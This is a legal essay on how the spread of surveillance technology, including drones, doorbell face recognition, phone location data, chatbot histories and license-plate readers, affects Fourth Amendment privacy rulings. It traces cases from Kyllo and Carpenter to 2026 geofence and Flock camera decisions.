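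Judge Karen Fort Hood, dissenting in *Long Lake Township v Todd Maxon* (2021), thought the spread of drones should weigh heavily in the decision. Owners had registered 873,144 drones with the federal government by February 2021, and some recreational drones did not need registration. The township's drone had recorded only what was visible to the naked eye, from airspace where anyone could fly a drone. Fort Hood shared the majority's concern about intrusive drones but concluded that *Ciraolo*, *Riley* and *Kyllo* ruled out a categorical warrant requirement for drones, though the legislature could enact one.

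Her figure is more than seventy times the 10,000 to 12,000 thermal imagers that Stevens counted. If ownership is the measure, drones are in general public use by almost any threshold. But ownership is weak evidence of how often people fly drones over strangers' land to look at it, which is closer to what O'Connor asked in *Riley*. The condition is also hard to apply to the Maxons' yard, because Scalia wrote his rule for the interior of homes and contrasted it with yards and uncovered parts of houses, where he admitted that the expectation test was harder to refine.

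The Michigan Supreme Court threw out the 2021 ruling and in 2024 decided the case, *Long Lake Township v Maxon*, without saying whether the flights were a search. It held unanimously that the exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court, does not apply when a township seeks only an order to stop a zoning violation. In a footnote, Justice Brian Zahra left the search question for a later case, explaining that drone technology was "rapidly evolving, as are people's expectations of privacy".

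Stuart Massa's *Peeping Town* (2025) argues that the court was wrong to admit the photographs and wrong to avoid deciding whether there had been a search. If Michigan's judges return to that question in ten years and consider how common drones are, they will find more in use, including some flown by townships that no ruling has stopped.

### A zoom lens in Alaska

John McKelvey lived in the woods north of Fairbanks, behind a gate and signs telling visitors to stay out. An informant told state troopers that he was growing marijuana in a translucent greenhouse. Two troopers flew past at an altitude of about 600 feet, staying at least roughly a quarter of a mile away, and photographed the greenhouse through a lens that magnified it about nine times. They saw plants in buckets, got a warrant and found methamphetamine, a rifle and cash.

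The state relied heavily on the argument that the troopers' methods were ordinary. Alaskans often travel in small planes, passengers bring cameras, and anyone can buy the lens the troopers used. The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled for McKelvey. Commercial availability, Justice Dario Borghesan wrote, "is not an appropriate measure" of whether surveillance violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. If it were, protection would shrink as technology advanced. He added that new technologies often become part of everyday life before people understand what they reveal. His example was online shoppers who receive advertisements for baby products before telling anyone about a pregnancy.

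The court asked Amsterdam's question about how much privacy a free society would have left, rather than how common planes and lenses were. Borghesan thought that people who feared being photographed in a swimsuit, or dancing with their children, would use their yards less freely. The prospect of cheap police drones strengthened his case for requiring a warrant.

Borghesan also addressed the state's factual claims. He found no support for the suggestion that pilots and passengers regularly examine people's yards, since they use their lenses to look at wildlife and scenery. This is Powell's distinction between flying over a house and inspecting it. He dismissed the satellite pictures partly because companies seldom update them, a reason that would weaken if frequent, detailed images became available. His main argument does not depend on either fact, but a court that relied on them alone would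 have to revisit its decision as people's habits and satellite images changed.

The ruling interprets the Alaska Constitution, which expressly protects privacy, and covers only areas around a home that the occupant has shielded from view on the ground. Alaska's intermediate appeals court had thought the same flight probably did not violate the Fourth Amendment. Two justices would have required a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home, with or without a lens. The ruling may have little practical effect, since the state's public safety department said its drone program had followed the same restrictions from the start, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom lens aerial photos of residents lawns*.

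### A doorbell camera on the street and at the window

Consumer cameras can now recognise faces. In December 2025, Ring began offering American customers a feature called Familiar Faces. The owner labels someone the camera has recorded, and later alerts include that person's name. Google's Nest cameras had offered something similar for years. Suppose a detective buys one of these cameras, leaves it in a parked car and labels a suspect the first time the suspect walks past. For the next month, the detective gets an alert whenever the suspect comes down the street.

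The rule in *Kyllo* does not help the suspect, because the camera has revealed nothing about the inside of a home. The number of cameras Ring has sold makes no difference under that rule. The suspect would have to rely on other decisions, such as those on long-term tracking. Prosecutors could still cite the cameras' popularity, borrowing from *Ciraolo* to argue that anyone may film a public street and that many people do.

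If the detective instead points the camera at the suspect's lit, uncurtained living room and gets an alert whenever the suspect is at home, the information plainly concerns the interior. Scalia cited *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which the police learned only that a can of ether was in a house, and that still counted as a search.

The suspect would struggle with two other elements. A thermal imager detects radiation that nobody can see, but a person on the pavement could see the suspect's face, and the software adds only a name and continuous monitoring. Prosecutors would call the naming an inference, and Scalia agreed that an inference is not a search. They would also argue that the detective did not need to enter the home, since a neighbour walking past could have recognised the suspect. Scalia wrote that an illegal method is not excused because police could have got the same information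 another way, but he also stressed that no outside observer could have detected the heat that night. His example of what police could do without breaking in was year-round surveillance of a house to learn how many people were inside. On these facts the police would probably win without the court having to consider how common the camera was.

The device's popularity becomes decisive if the detective can't see inside without it. Suppose the suspect instead lives in a tenth-floor flat, and the detective uses a camera with a powerful zoom lens that can recognise a face nobody on the street could make out. A judge who counted sales might find that both the lens and the recognition software were in general public use. A judge who followed O'Connor would ask how regularly people identify strangers through tenth-floor windows, and would probably find a search. An Alaskan judge applying the state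 constitution would reject sales as the measure.

The result also depends on how a judge describes the device. A Ring owner's camera recognises only people the owner has labelled. If the detective compared the face with millions of police photographs, the popularity of doorbell cameras would be weak evidence that the technology is in general public use, because ordinary owners have no such database. A prosecutor would describe the technology broadly, as a camera that recognises faces, and the defence would describe it as a search of police records. Scalia's opinion in *Kyllo* gives no guidance on this choice, since nobody in the case disputed what the device was.

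A prosecutor would struggle to argue that one alert from the tenth floor revealed too little to count as a search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a ruling on phone-location data, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Kyllo* for the principle that when the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies regardless of the "quality or quantity of information" officials obtain. Unlike the rule about devices in general public use, that principle does not weaken as a technology becomes more common.

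## When people cannot avoid sharing their data

*Kyllo* suggests that police may find it easier to use a device without a warrant once the device is common. But when a service becomes so common that people cannot avoid it, its popularity can protect its customers, because they do not freely give it their data. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2018 and extended it in 2026, both times to avoid applying a rule it had made in the 1970s.

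### Cheques and dialled numbers

That rule, the third-party doctrine, dates from *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the government had obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had "voluntarily conveyed" the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. It reasoned that anyone who reveals their affairs to another person takes the risk that this person will tell the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to dialled phone numbers, which callers give to the telephone company to be connected.

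In these cases, "voluntarily" meant little more than that nobody had compelled the customer. The law professor Daniel Solove points out on his blog TeachPrivacy (2026) that phones and banks were already indispensable to daily life when the Court decided them. If it had asked whether people could reasonably do without these services, Miller and Smith would both have had a good argument. As first applied, the doctrine gave people no extra protection when a service became a necessity, and it exposed more information to the police as people did more of their business through companies.

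### Phone records in *Carpenter*

The Court changed course in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores used a court order, without a warrant, to get a suspect's location records from his mobile phone companies. A phone creates such a record whenever it connects to one of the company's antennas. The records for the suspect, Timothy Carpenter, covered 127 days and contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day, each placing the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

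Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, refused to apply the third-party doctrine for two reasons. First, location records were far more revealing than the limited information in *Miller* and *Smith*, because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Second, customers had not truly shared the records, because phones were "indispensable to participation in modern society" and generated location records without the user doing anything except switching them on.

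Widespread use supports only the second of these reasons. It defeats the government's argument that the customer gave the data away, but it does not explain why the data deserved protection. For that, the Court relied on how much the records revealed and on Alito's observation in *Jones* that people had never expected the police to be able to log someone's every movement. *Carpenter* would therefore do little to protect trivial information, even if it came from a service that everyone uses.

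Roberts called the decision narrow. It did not overturn *Miller* or *Smith*, and it held only that obtaining seven days of records was a search, leaving open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

### A robbery in Midlothian

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man walked into a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. He then pulled out a gun, forced the manager to open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Camera footage showed him approaching from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a mobile phone. Police learned nothing more, so in June they applied for a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were inside a marked area at a particular time.

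They sent the warrant to Google, whose Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Some 500 million people had turned it on. The geofence was a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google supplied anonymous data for every phone in the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19 users.
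2. Officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied their movements inside and outside the circle from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m.
3. Officers picked three of the nine, and Google gave their names.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area just after it. Chatrie pleaded guilty but appealed, arguing that the location data should have been kept out of the case. The appeals court split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

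The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Chatrie by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property. Justices Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

Kagan thought the case followed easily from *Carpenter*. Location History made about 720 records a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could show which floor of a building someone was on. It was also more personal than phone-company records, which most customers never see. Google's users could look up where they had eaten or been on holiday, and could edit the entries, so Kagan compared the record to a private journal. She grouped it with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

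The government's main argument was that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, and that police could use a geofence to see who attended a gun show or a political rally. The short period was also a weak limit, since officers could choose any two hours from a complete record. The government conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what they will find, so what they find cannot decide whether they have made a search.

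The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held the last two steps unlawful because officers, not a judge, chose whom to investigate further. She noted that the officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and had narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Chatrie may gain nothing from winning, because courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained while relying in good faith on a warrant. Google also moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Other companies still hold similar data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice lets its apps collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific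 limit on how long the company may keep them.

### Does it matter how many people opted in?

The government also argued that people who used Location History had chosen to share their movements. Carrying a phone might be unavoidable, it said, but Location History was optional. Users had to turn it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so, which the government took as evidence that people could manage without it. At oral argument, the government's lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of active account holders had enabled the feature.

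On this view, the spread of a technology directly increases legal protection. The first people to use a new feature would have none, but once four-fifths of customers used it, they might all be protected, even though the feature and the data were the same. Under *Kyllo*, popularity may have the opposite effect, and both rules could apply to a single product. As sales of a doorbell camera rose, police could more easily argue that it was in general public use, while its owners could more easily argue that they had not voluntarily shared their footage with the manufacturer.

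Kagan first disputed that turning on Location History was much of a choice. Google asked people to enable it when they opened an account, when they set up an Android phone and again when they set up various apps. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell users in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that police might get the data. The one-third figure was also probably too low, because it seemed to include account holders in countries such as China, where collecting this data is illegal.

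She then asked how a court could apply a rule based on participation. What percentage would be enough? Would users lose protection if a popular feature went out of fashion? If nearly everyone in one age group used a feature, would a defendant of that age be protected but not an older one? Should a court count users of rival services that do the same thing? Users and police officers need to know the answers in advance, but they could not.

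Kagan's broadest objection was that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in. Sending an email through Gmail, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry are all optional, and all put private material on a company's servers. If opting in meant giving up protection, little on a phone would be protected. Kagan concluded that users do not share private information in the relevant sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

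The phone's popularity still matters in this reasoning. Kagan began her account of the facts by noting that 91 per cent of Americans own a smartphone, up from 56 per cent in 2013, and she repeated *Carpenter*'s description of phones as a "pervasive and insistent part of daily life". Data from a feature that few people use is protected because the feature runs on a device that nearly everyone uses. This approach is much more stable than the government's rule, because apps come and go while phone ownership has kept rising. But it gives less help to someone whose data comes from a separate device that few people own, such as camera glasses, unless a court treats the device as an extension of the phone.

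The point about Google's prompts is weaker. If users' claim that they did not share their movements depends on Google's failure to explain what it was collecting, a clearer prompt would weaken that claim. This is Tokson's worry that protection based on ignorance shrinks as people learn more. Alito noted that Google did tell users it could give their information to law enforcement. Kagan's argument about ordinary phone use does not have this weakness, because people need phones even if they have read all the terms.

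### The case for the dissent

Alito thought that *Miller* plainly covered Chatrie's data. Google used the data for its own business, including targeted advertising, rather than just storing it for him, and gave him a service in return, much as a bank does for its customers. Alito also argued that the case lacked each of the features that had justified the exception in *Carpenter*. Police had obtained two hours of data instead of months. The circle was centred on a credit union, a public place, and if the data had revealed what Chatrie did somewhere private, a court could have excluded only that part. Finally, phones work without Location History, and Alito saw strong evidence of this in the fact that most account holders did not use it.

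Barrett joined this part of the dissent and wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*. She disagreed with the majority because she thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his movements to Google. Seven of the nine justices either accepted *Carpenter* or, in Gorsuch's case, found a search on other grounds.

Elsewhere in his opinion, in a passage that Thomas joined, Alito listed nine qualities the Court has considered in judging a surveillance technology, including its cost, its accuracy and its "prevalence". He did not say whether prevalence weakens or strengthens protection, and the cases he cited differ, since widespread use may weaken protection under *Kyllo* but strengthened it in *Carpenter*. Writing only for himself, he also complained that the majority now required a warrant "regardless of how widespread a technology is" and however easily users could opt out, although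 *Carpenter* had relied on nearly everyone having a phone.

The complaint fairly describes how the Court now treats individual features. Someone who installs an obscure running app has a real alternative, but gets the same protection for location data as someone who merely carries a phone. The two sides differ most in practice over services that are not yet widespread. Once a service is universal, Alito's argument that people choose to share their data also loses most of its force, though he could still argue that the police asked for too little data to matter.

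Alito's strongest objection concerns bank records. Payment cards are now about as hard to avoid as phones, and card records can show which clinics, churches and political groups a person pays. Under *Miller*, police still need no warrant for them. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* finds Alito's predictions of upheaval overblown but agrees that the Court has not fully explained why it treats bank records differently from phone location data. The reason cannot be that phones are harder to avoid, so much depends on how revealing a judge thinks the records are and whether customers regard them as their own.

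### Chatbots, photo libraries and home cameras

The majority opinion does not mention AI, and commentators differ on what its reasoning requires. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) describe a two-part test of whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to have it. Solove finds three limits on the third-party doctrine, covering data that amounts to an exhaustive record of a life, data from services people cannot do without, and data they regard as their own. On his reading, any one of these may be enough.

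Chatbot histories have a strong claim to protection on either reading. People describe their plans and fears to chatbots at length, and can go back and reread what they wrote. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the reasoning in *Chatrie* fits these records even though its holding covers only location. They would combine that reasoning with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider.

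Prosecutors could argue that a chatbot user wants the company's software to read the prompt, which makes the company look more like Miller's bank than a storage locker. But Google's software also had to read Chatrie's location to give him travel updates, and that did not defeat his claim. Prosecutors could also argue that chatbots are optional. That argument worked poorly for Location History, but Kagan wrote about people using phones, and a court would have to decide whether the same prompt typed on an office computer deserves the same protection.

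As of May 2026, federal courts did not appear to have decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investigators often get warrants anyway, partly because the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on data held by service providers, requires one for some material. State courts have disagreed about Google searches, the closest comparison. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, reports that Colorado's highest court recognised a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution in 2023, while Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their search history. The Pennsylvania ruling came before *Chatrie* and now looks harder to defend.

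Even if police need a warrant, it is unclear how broad it may be. In 2025, federal agents were looking for a suspect who had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt. A request that specific might find one person, but a request for everyone who had asked about a particular poison would resemble a geofence search, and the Court left open whether any warrant can authorise that kind of search.

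Photo libraries have the clearest support, because Kagan named photographs among the things that users reasonably regard as their own. Her remark was not part of the holding, but a lower court would find it hard to ignore. Police might ask a company to run face recognition across its customers' libraries and hand over only the names of those whose pictures included a suspect. The company would be doing the analysis, but the majority in *Chatrie* found a search even though Google had likewise searched its own database and given police the results.

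It is less clear how the law protects conclusions that a company's software draws about its customers. An album sorted by face, which the customer can see and correct, resembles the timeline that Google built from Location History. A hidden estimate that a customer is pregnant or depressed is unlike a journal, because the customer never consults it. The customer would have to rely on *Carpenter*, which protected phone-company records because they were revealing and unavoidable, even though customers never saw them. *Chatrie* also regulates how police get data, but gives little guidance on what they may infer once they lawfully have it. The Court also did not decide whether police may buy such data.

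Home cameras raise different privacy questions for owners and neighbours. An owner who stores clips with the manufacturer and watches them on a phone can make most of Chatrie's arguments, and has an even stronger claim if the camera is indoors and shows who was home. A neighbour whom the camera recognises on the pavement never shared anything with the manufacturer, so the third-party doctrine should not apply, and avoiding every doorbell camera on the street may be harder than giving up a phone. But the footage is not the neighbour's own record, the owner can choose to give it to the police, and it shows only what anyone outside could have seen. The last point matters because Kagan relied partly on the fact that people carry phones indoors when she distinguished Chatrie's case from an older one about a car on public roads.

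## Camera networks and AI search in the courts

In *Chatrie*, Kagan set apart an older case about a car on public roads, *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Officers in Minnesota suspected several men of making illegal drugs. With a chemical company's help, they hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform that one of the men was about to buy, then followed the drum by car. When the driver began taking evasive turns, the officers fell back and lost the signal. About an hour later, they picked it up again from a helicopter, near a cabin in Wisconsin. They watched the cabin for three days, got a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

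The Supreme Court held that the tracking was not a search. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that someone driving on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another", since anyone could have seen the car go by. Leroy Knotts, who occupied the cabin, warned that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen 24 hours a day. Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, there would be "time enough then" to ask whether different principles should apply.

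His reply put off the question of mass surveillance until such surveillance existed. A driver who wants a court to consider that question must now prove how widespread the cameras are, and prosecutors can use the same evidence to argue that nobody still expects to avoid them.

### Adding up the sightings

Antoine Jones, the suspect whose car federal agents tracked by GPS for 28 days, won his case in the federal appeals court in Washington before it reached the Supreme Court. The government relied on *Knotts*. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), named after a co-defendant, Judge Douglas Ginsburg rejected that argument using what lawyers now call the aggregation or mosaic theory, which holds that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search. He reasoned that Jones had not exposed the whole month of his movements to the public, because the chance that a stranger would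 watch every journey someone makes for a month is practically nil. He added that a month of journeys reveals far more than any single trip, and could show whether a driver was "a weekly church goer, a heavy drinker, a regular at the gym" or an unfaithful husband.

Ginsburg's argument that a stranger is unlikely to observe all of a person's movements over a month falls under Kerr's probabilistic model. It weakens as cameras multiply, because a network that records every car makes such observation likely. Ginsburg's other argument, about what a month of movements reveals, does not depend on the number of cameras.

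The Supreme Court upheld Jones's victory in 2012, but the majority's reasoning rested on the attached device, so it does not help a driver photographed from a pole. Such a driver can rely instead on the concurrences by Alito and Justice Sonia Sotomayor. Sotomayor asked whether people reasonably expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that lets it learn their beliefs and habits. She pointed to trips to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer, a union meeting or a mosque. In *Carpenter*, a majority drew on both opinions to recognise an expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Much of the litigation over cameras since then has depended on how courts interpret the word "whole".

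### Planes over Baltimore and poles in Illinois

In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a contractor to film the city from the air. Its planes covered about 90 per cent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, according to Judge Mark Davis's opinion in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (E.D. Va. 2026). People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, and the contractor kept the pictures for 45 days. Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a local campaign group, sued. The city dropped the program after what the court called "mixed results", but it kept some of the data, so the case went on.

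A closely divided Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states, ruled for the group in 2021. The majority held that police conduct a search when they open such a record, and compared the program to putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city. Blurring the dots did not change the result, because police could identify people from where the dots went. The majority accepted that people expect security cameras on the street and know that an officer might tail them for a while, but held that a record of everyone's outdoor movements for 45 days went beyond the "ordinary capacity" of police.

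A later court could read that phrase differently, because what police can ordinarily do changes with their equipment. A judge in a city full of drones might consider a month and a half of tracking ordinary. The majority's other reason, that the record let police deduce the pattern of a person's life, would still apply.

Within a month, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided *United States v. Tuggle* (2021). Investigators looking into a methamphetamine ring had used three cameras, mounted on poles on public property, to film the outside of Travis Tuggle's house in Mattoon, Illinois, for about 18 months without a warrant. The footage showed more than 100 suspected drug deliveries. Judge Joel Flaum held that the filming was not a search because cameras were in general public use, police were entitled to put these ones where they did, and they showed what any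 passer-by could have seen. He distinguished *Carpenter* because the cameras recorded Tuggle's comings and goings at one house but not where he went in between.

Flaum was openly uneasy about the consequences of this reasoning. He wrote that once a technology becomes widespread, the Constitution may stop protecting people from the government's use of it, because that use no longer violates society's expectations. He imagined a near future with millions more cameras that record constantly and keep the footage indefinitely. This is the circularity argument, and Flaum made it while applying the test it criticises. He did not strictly need to rely on the popularity of cameras, because Tuggle's driveway was in plain view of the street and *Ciraolo* would probably have been enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

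### Seventy-five clusters in Norfolk

Several courts have adopted a rule for license plate readers that strengthens a driver's case as cameras are added. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts found that four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod recorded too little for their use to count as a search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* tested how many cameras would be enough.

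Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued over Norfolk's Flock cameras with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian public-interest law firm. Judge Davis let the case proceed in early 2025, writing that "a reasonable person could believe that society's expectations" of privacy were being violated (Institute for Justice, 2025). In January 2026, after reviewing the evidence, he ruled for the city.

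Norfolk police operated 176 cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions, in commercial areas, near freeway ramps and on the main roads into the city. Some junctions had four cameras. Each camera photographed nearly every vehicle travelling in one direction, day and night. Software logged the plate, make, type and colour, along with features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, and officers could search for any of these. The system generally kept the data for 21 days. Police could also see data from 43 Flock cameras whose private owners in Norfolk had agreed to share it.

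In four and a half months, the cameras photographed Schmidt's vehicles about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times, which produced an average of two or three full plate matches a day. On days with more than one match, the matches were on average 3.5 miles apart for one plaintiff and 2.5 for the other, with an average gap of 45 to 50 minutes. Both plaintiffs' main cars were among the five per cent that the system recorded most often.

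Davis concluded that the cameras did not record all, or nearly all, of anyone's movements. The phone records in *Carpenter* had produced 30 to 50 times as many data points a day. Norfolk covers 66 square miles and has about 1,700 miles of road, and the cameras could see a car at only 75 places. They could not consistently show where a trip began or ended or where the driver had stopped. Davis wrote that the system had "many thousands more blind spots than it has unblinking eyes" and compared it to laying a sheet of black paper with 75 holes over Baltimore's aerial pictures. The cameras also lost track of a driver who got out of the car, whereas phones can be tracked indoors.

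The plaintiffs replied that police could fill in the gaps, and their experts showed that computer models could help reconstruct a likely route. Davis rejected this "jigsaw" argument. In Baltimore, police only had to identify the person who appeared as a dot, because the aerial record already showed their movements. In Norfolk, he thought, the more officers had to add by tailing a suspect or collecting doorbell footage, the less the plate readers themselves had tracked anyone. His distinction is sensible if filling in the gaps takes labour, but weaker if software can do it in seconds from data that police already hold.

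Davis also considered Virginia's law on plate readers, which took effect in July 2025. It cut the retention period from 30 days to 21, limited the purposes for which police could search the data and barred them from sharing it outside the state. He took the law as "at least some indication" that using the cameras within its limits did not breach the public's reasonable expectations, though he insisted that courts must not simply defer to legislators. On this reasoning, residents who persuade their representatives to restrict a surveillance tool also supply evidence that they accept the uses the law still allows.

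He wrote that surveillance by plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but his answer for Norfolk was "not today". In a footnote, he imagined a city with a camera at one street corner, "and the next, and the next", and acknowledged that the result there might follow the concurrences in *Jones*.

Norfolk may be a long way from that point. If the city had ten times as many clusters and photographed the plaintiffs ten times as often, it would record them 20 to 30 times a day, less than a third of the rate in *Carpenter*. Davis said that no fixed number sets the limit, so a court could stop the city earlier. But a judge who used *Carpenter*'s rate as the yardstick would let a network grow far larger before calling it a search.

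The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the same court that had ruled against Baltimore. The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported them in April. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that the appeal was still pending in October. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard argument on Flock cameras in October 2026, as Kerr notes in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. Bilyk (2026) reports in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* that the Seventh Circuit was about to take up a challenge to Illinois's license plate readers in September.

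### Fifty sightings in Oklahoma

Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Tulsa County deputy sheriff, Freddie Alaniz, began following a rental car only because of its California plates. He looked up the plate in Flock's national database, which requires officers to enter a reason for each search, and typed "traffic violation" and "investigation". According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he had not yet seen a violation, although Smalley's account puts an unsignalled lane change before the search. The database returned a month of records showing more than fifty sightings in several states. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

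On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the lookup was a search requiring a warrant and excluded the drugs from the case. She acknowledged that plate readers reveal less than phones do. But phones also move through public places "where people can see you in plain view", she wrote, and the Supreme Court had still protected their records. She was troubled by a system that logs every passing vehicle and lets officers use the log for any purpose, whenever convenient. She said this approached a "dragnet-type law enforcement practice", the phrase Rehnquist had used 43 years earlier when he put off the question.

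Hill's ruling does not bind other judges, and in late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, declined to follow it. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had asked Lewis to exclude plate-reader evidence. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis relied on *Knotts* and described each record as "a snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road. Hill had written that as plate readers spread, they could become like a fleet of drones over a city, missing nothing. Lewis replied that judges have to decide on present facts and not speculate about what the cameras might do later.

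His objection is fair about the drones, which do not yet exist in that form, but less persuasive about the rest of Hill's ruling, since she had a real month of sightings before her. The harder question for Hill is why that month was enough when the drivers in Norfolk had left a denser record and lost. The table compares the main location cases.

| Case | What the record held | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
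| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone locations over 127 days, about 101 a day | Yes |
| Baltimore (2021) | Nearly all outdoor movement on up to 45 days, in daylight | Yes |
| Norfolk (January 2026) | Two or three plate matches a day, kept for 21 days | No |
| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Up to two hours of phone locations, about one every two minutes | Yes |
| Oklahoma (October 2026) | A month of plate sightings, about two a day | Yes |

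Density cannot explain why Kyle won and the Norfolk plaintiffs lost, but two other differences might. Police had looked up Kyle's car, whereas Norfolk police had never looked up Schmidt's or Arrington's outside the lawsuit. And *Chatrie*, decided between the two rulings, rejected the idea that obtaining a small amount of data cannot be a search. Hill cited it repeatedly. The main dispute is over how far *Chatrie* reaches. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice told Smalley that its factors fit plate readers "to a T". Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology*, the vendor's own argument, stresses that Kagan contrasted Google's data with surveillance "confined to public roads".

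Scholars and journalists also disagree about which way the courts are moving. Reason describes rulings against the cameras as rare exceptions, and notes that a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's license plate readers the day after Hill ruled. State appeals courts have also sided with police. Virginia's found in *Commonwealth v. Church* (2025) that Norfolk's network, then 172 cameras with 30 days of storage, was less intrusive than the tracking in *Carpenter*. Flock Safety, which sells such cameras, reports in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* that a Washington court called the comparison with phone tracking "uncompelling" in *State v. Simonson*. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, takes recent federal and state decisions as a sign that warrantless use is unconstitutional. Police have won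 far more cases than they have lost, so Tokson's view depends on giving more weight to the latest rulings, and Lewis's decision, two weeks after his article, went against that view.

Kerr expects the split to widen. He sees only two coherent positions: looking up a plate is always a search, or it is never a search on public roads. Most people would prefer something in between, but a rule based on the number of cameras would encourage towns to stay just under the limit. A rule based on combining data would be hard to apply, and he notes that connecting scattered facts used to be considered good police work.

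Neither of his two clear-cut rules depends on how common the cameras are, and one gives drivers no protection. Only the awkward intermediate rule increases protection as the network grows.

### Why a ruling against the cameras comes late

Even under that middle rule, the law may lag far behind the cameras, partly because police departments build networks a few poles at a time and no single installation stands out as the one that went too far. A court judges the network described in the evidence, which is often out of date by the time of the ruling. The plate counts in the Norfolk case come from early 2025, and the appeal concerns the same record.

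The area considered also matters, because Davis measured the blind spots in one city but a lookup can search cameras elsewhere. Sanders recounts from earlier press reports that in May 2025, Texas authorities searching for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion checked 83,000 cameras nationwide, including some in states where abortion is legal. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* puts the number of Flock cameras at about 120,000. A town with ten cameras may therefore give its officers access to far more information than those ten collect. Virginia's law limits such sharing, but many of the sightings that troubled Hill came from outside Oklahoma.

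Early rulings also continue to influence courts after the facts behind them have changed. Lewis's line about not speculating on the future comes almost word for word from a 2024 decision about plate readers in Richmond, Virginia, which Davis also quoted. The Richmond judge meant it as a caution against extending the ruling to larger networks, but in Alabama it became a reason for rejecting a challenge. Appeals court rulings have an even more lasting effect, because trial judges in the region must follow them and later panels usually do. The Chicago judges who consider Illinois's plate readers will have to contend with *Tuggle*.

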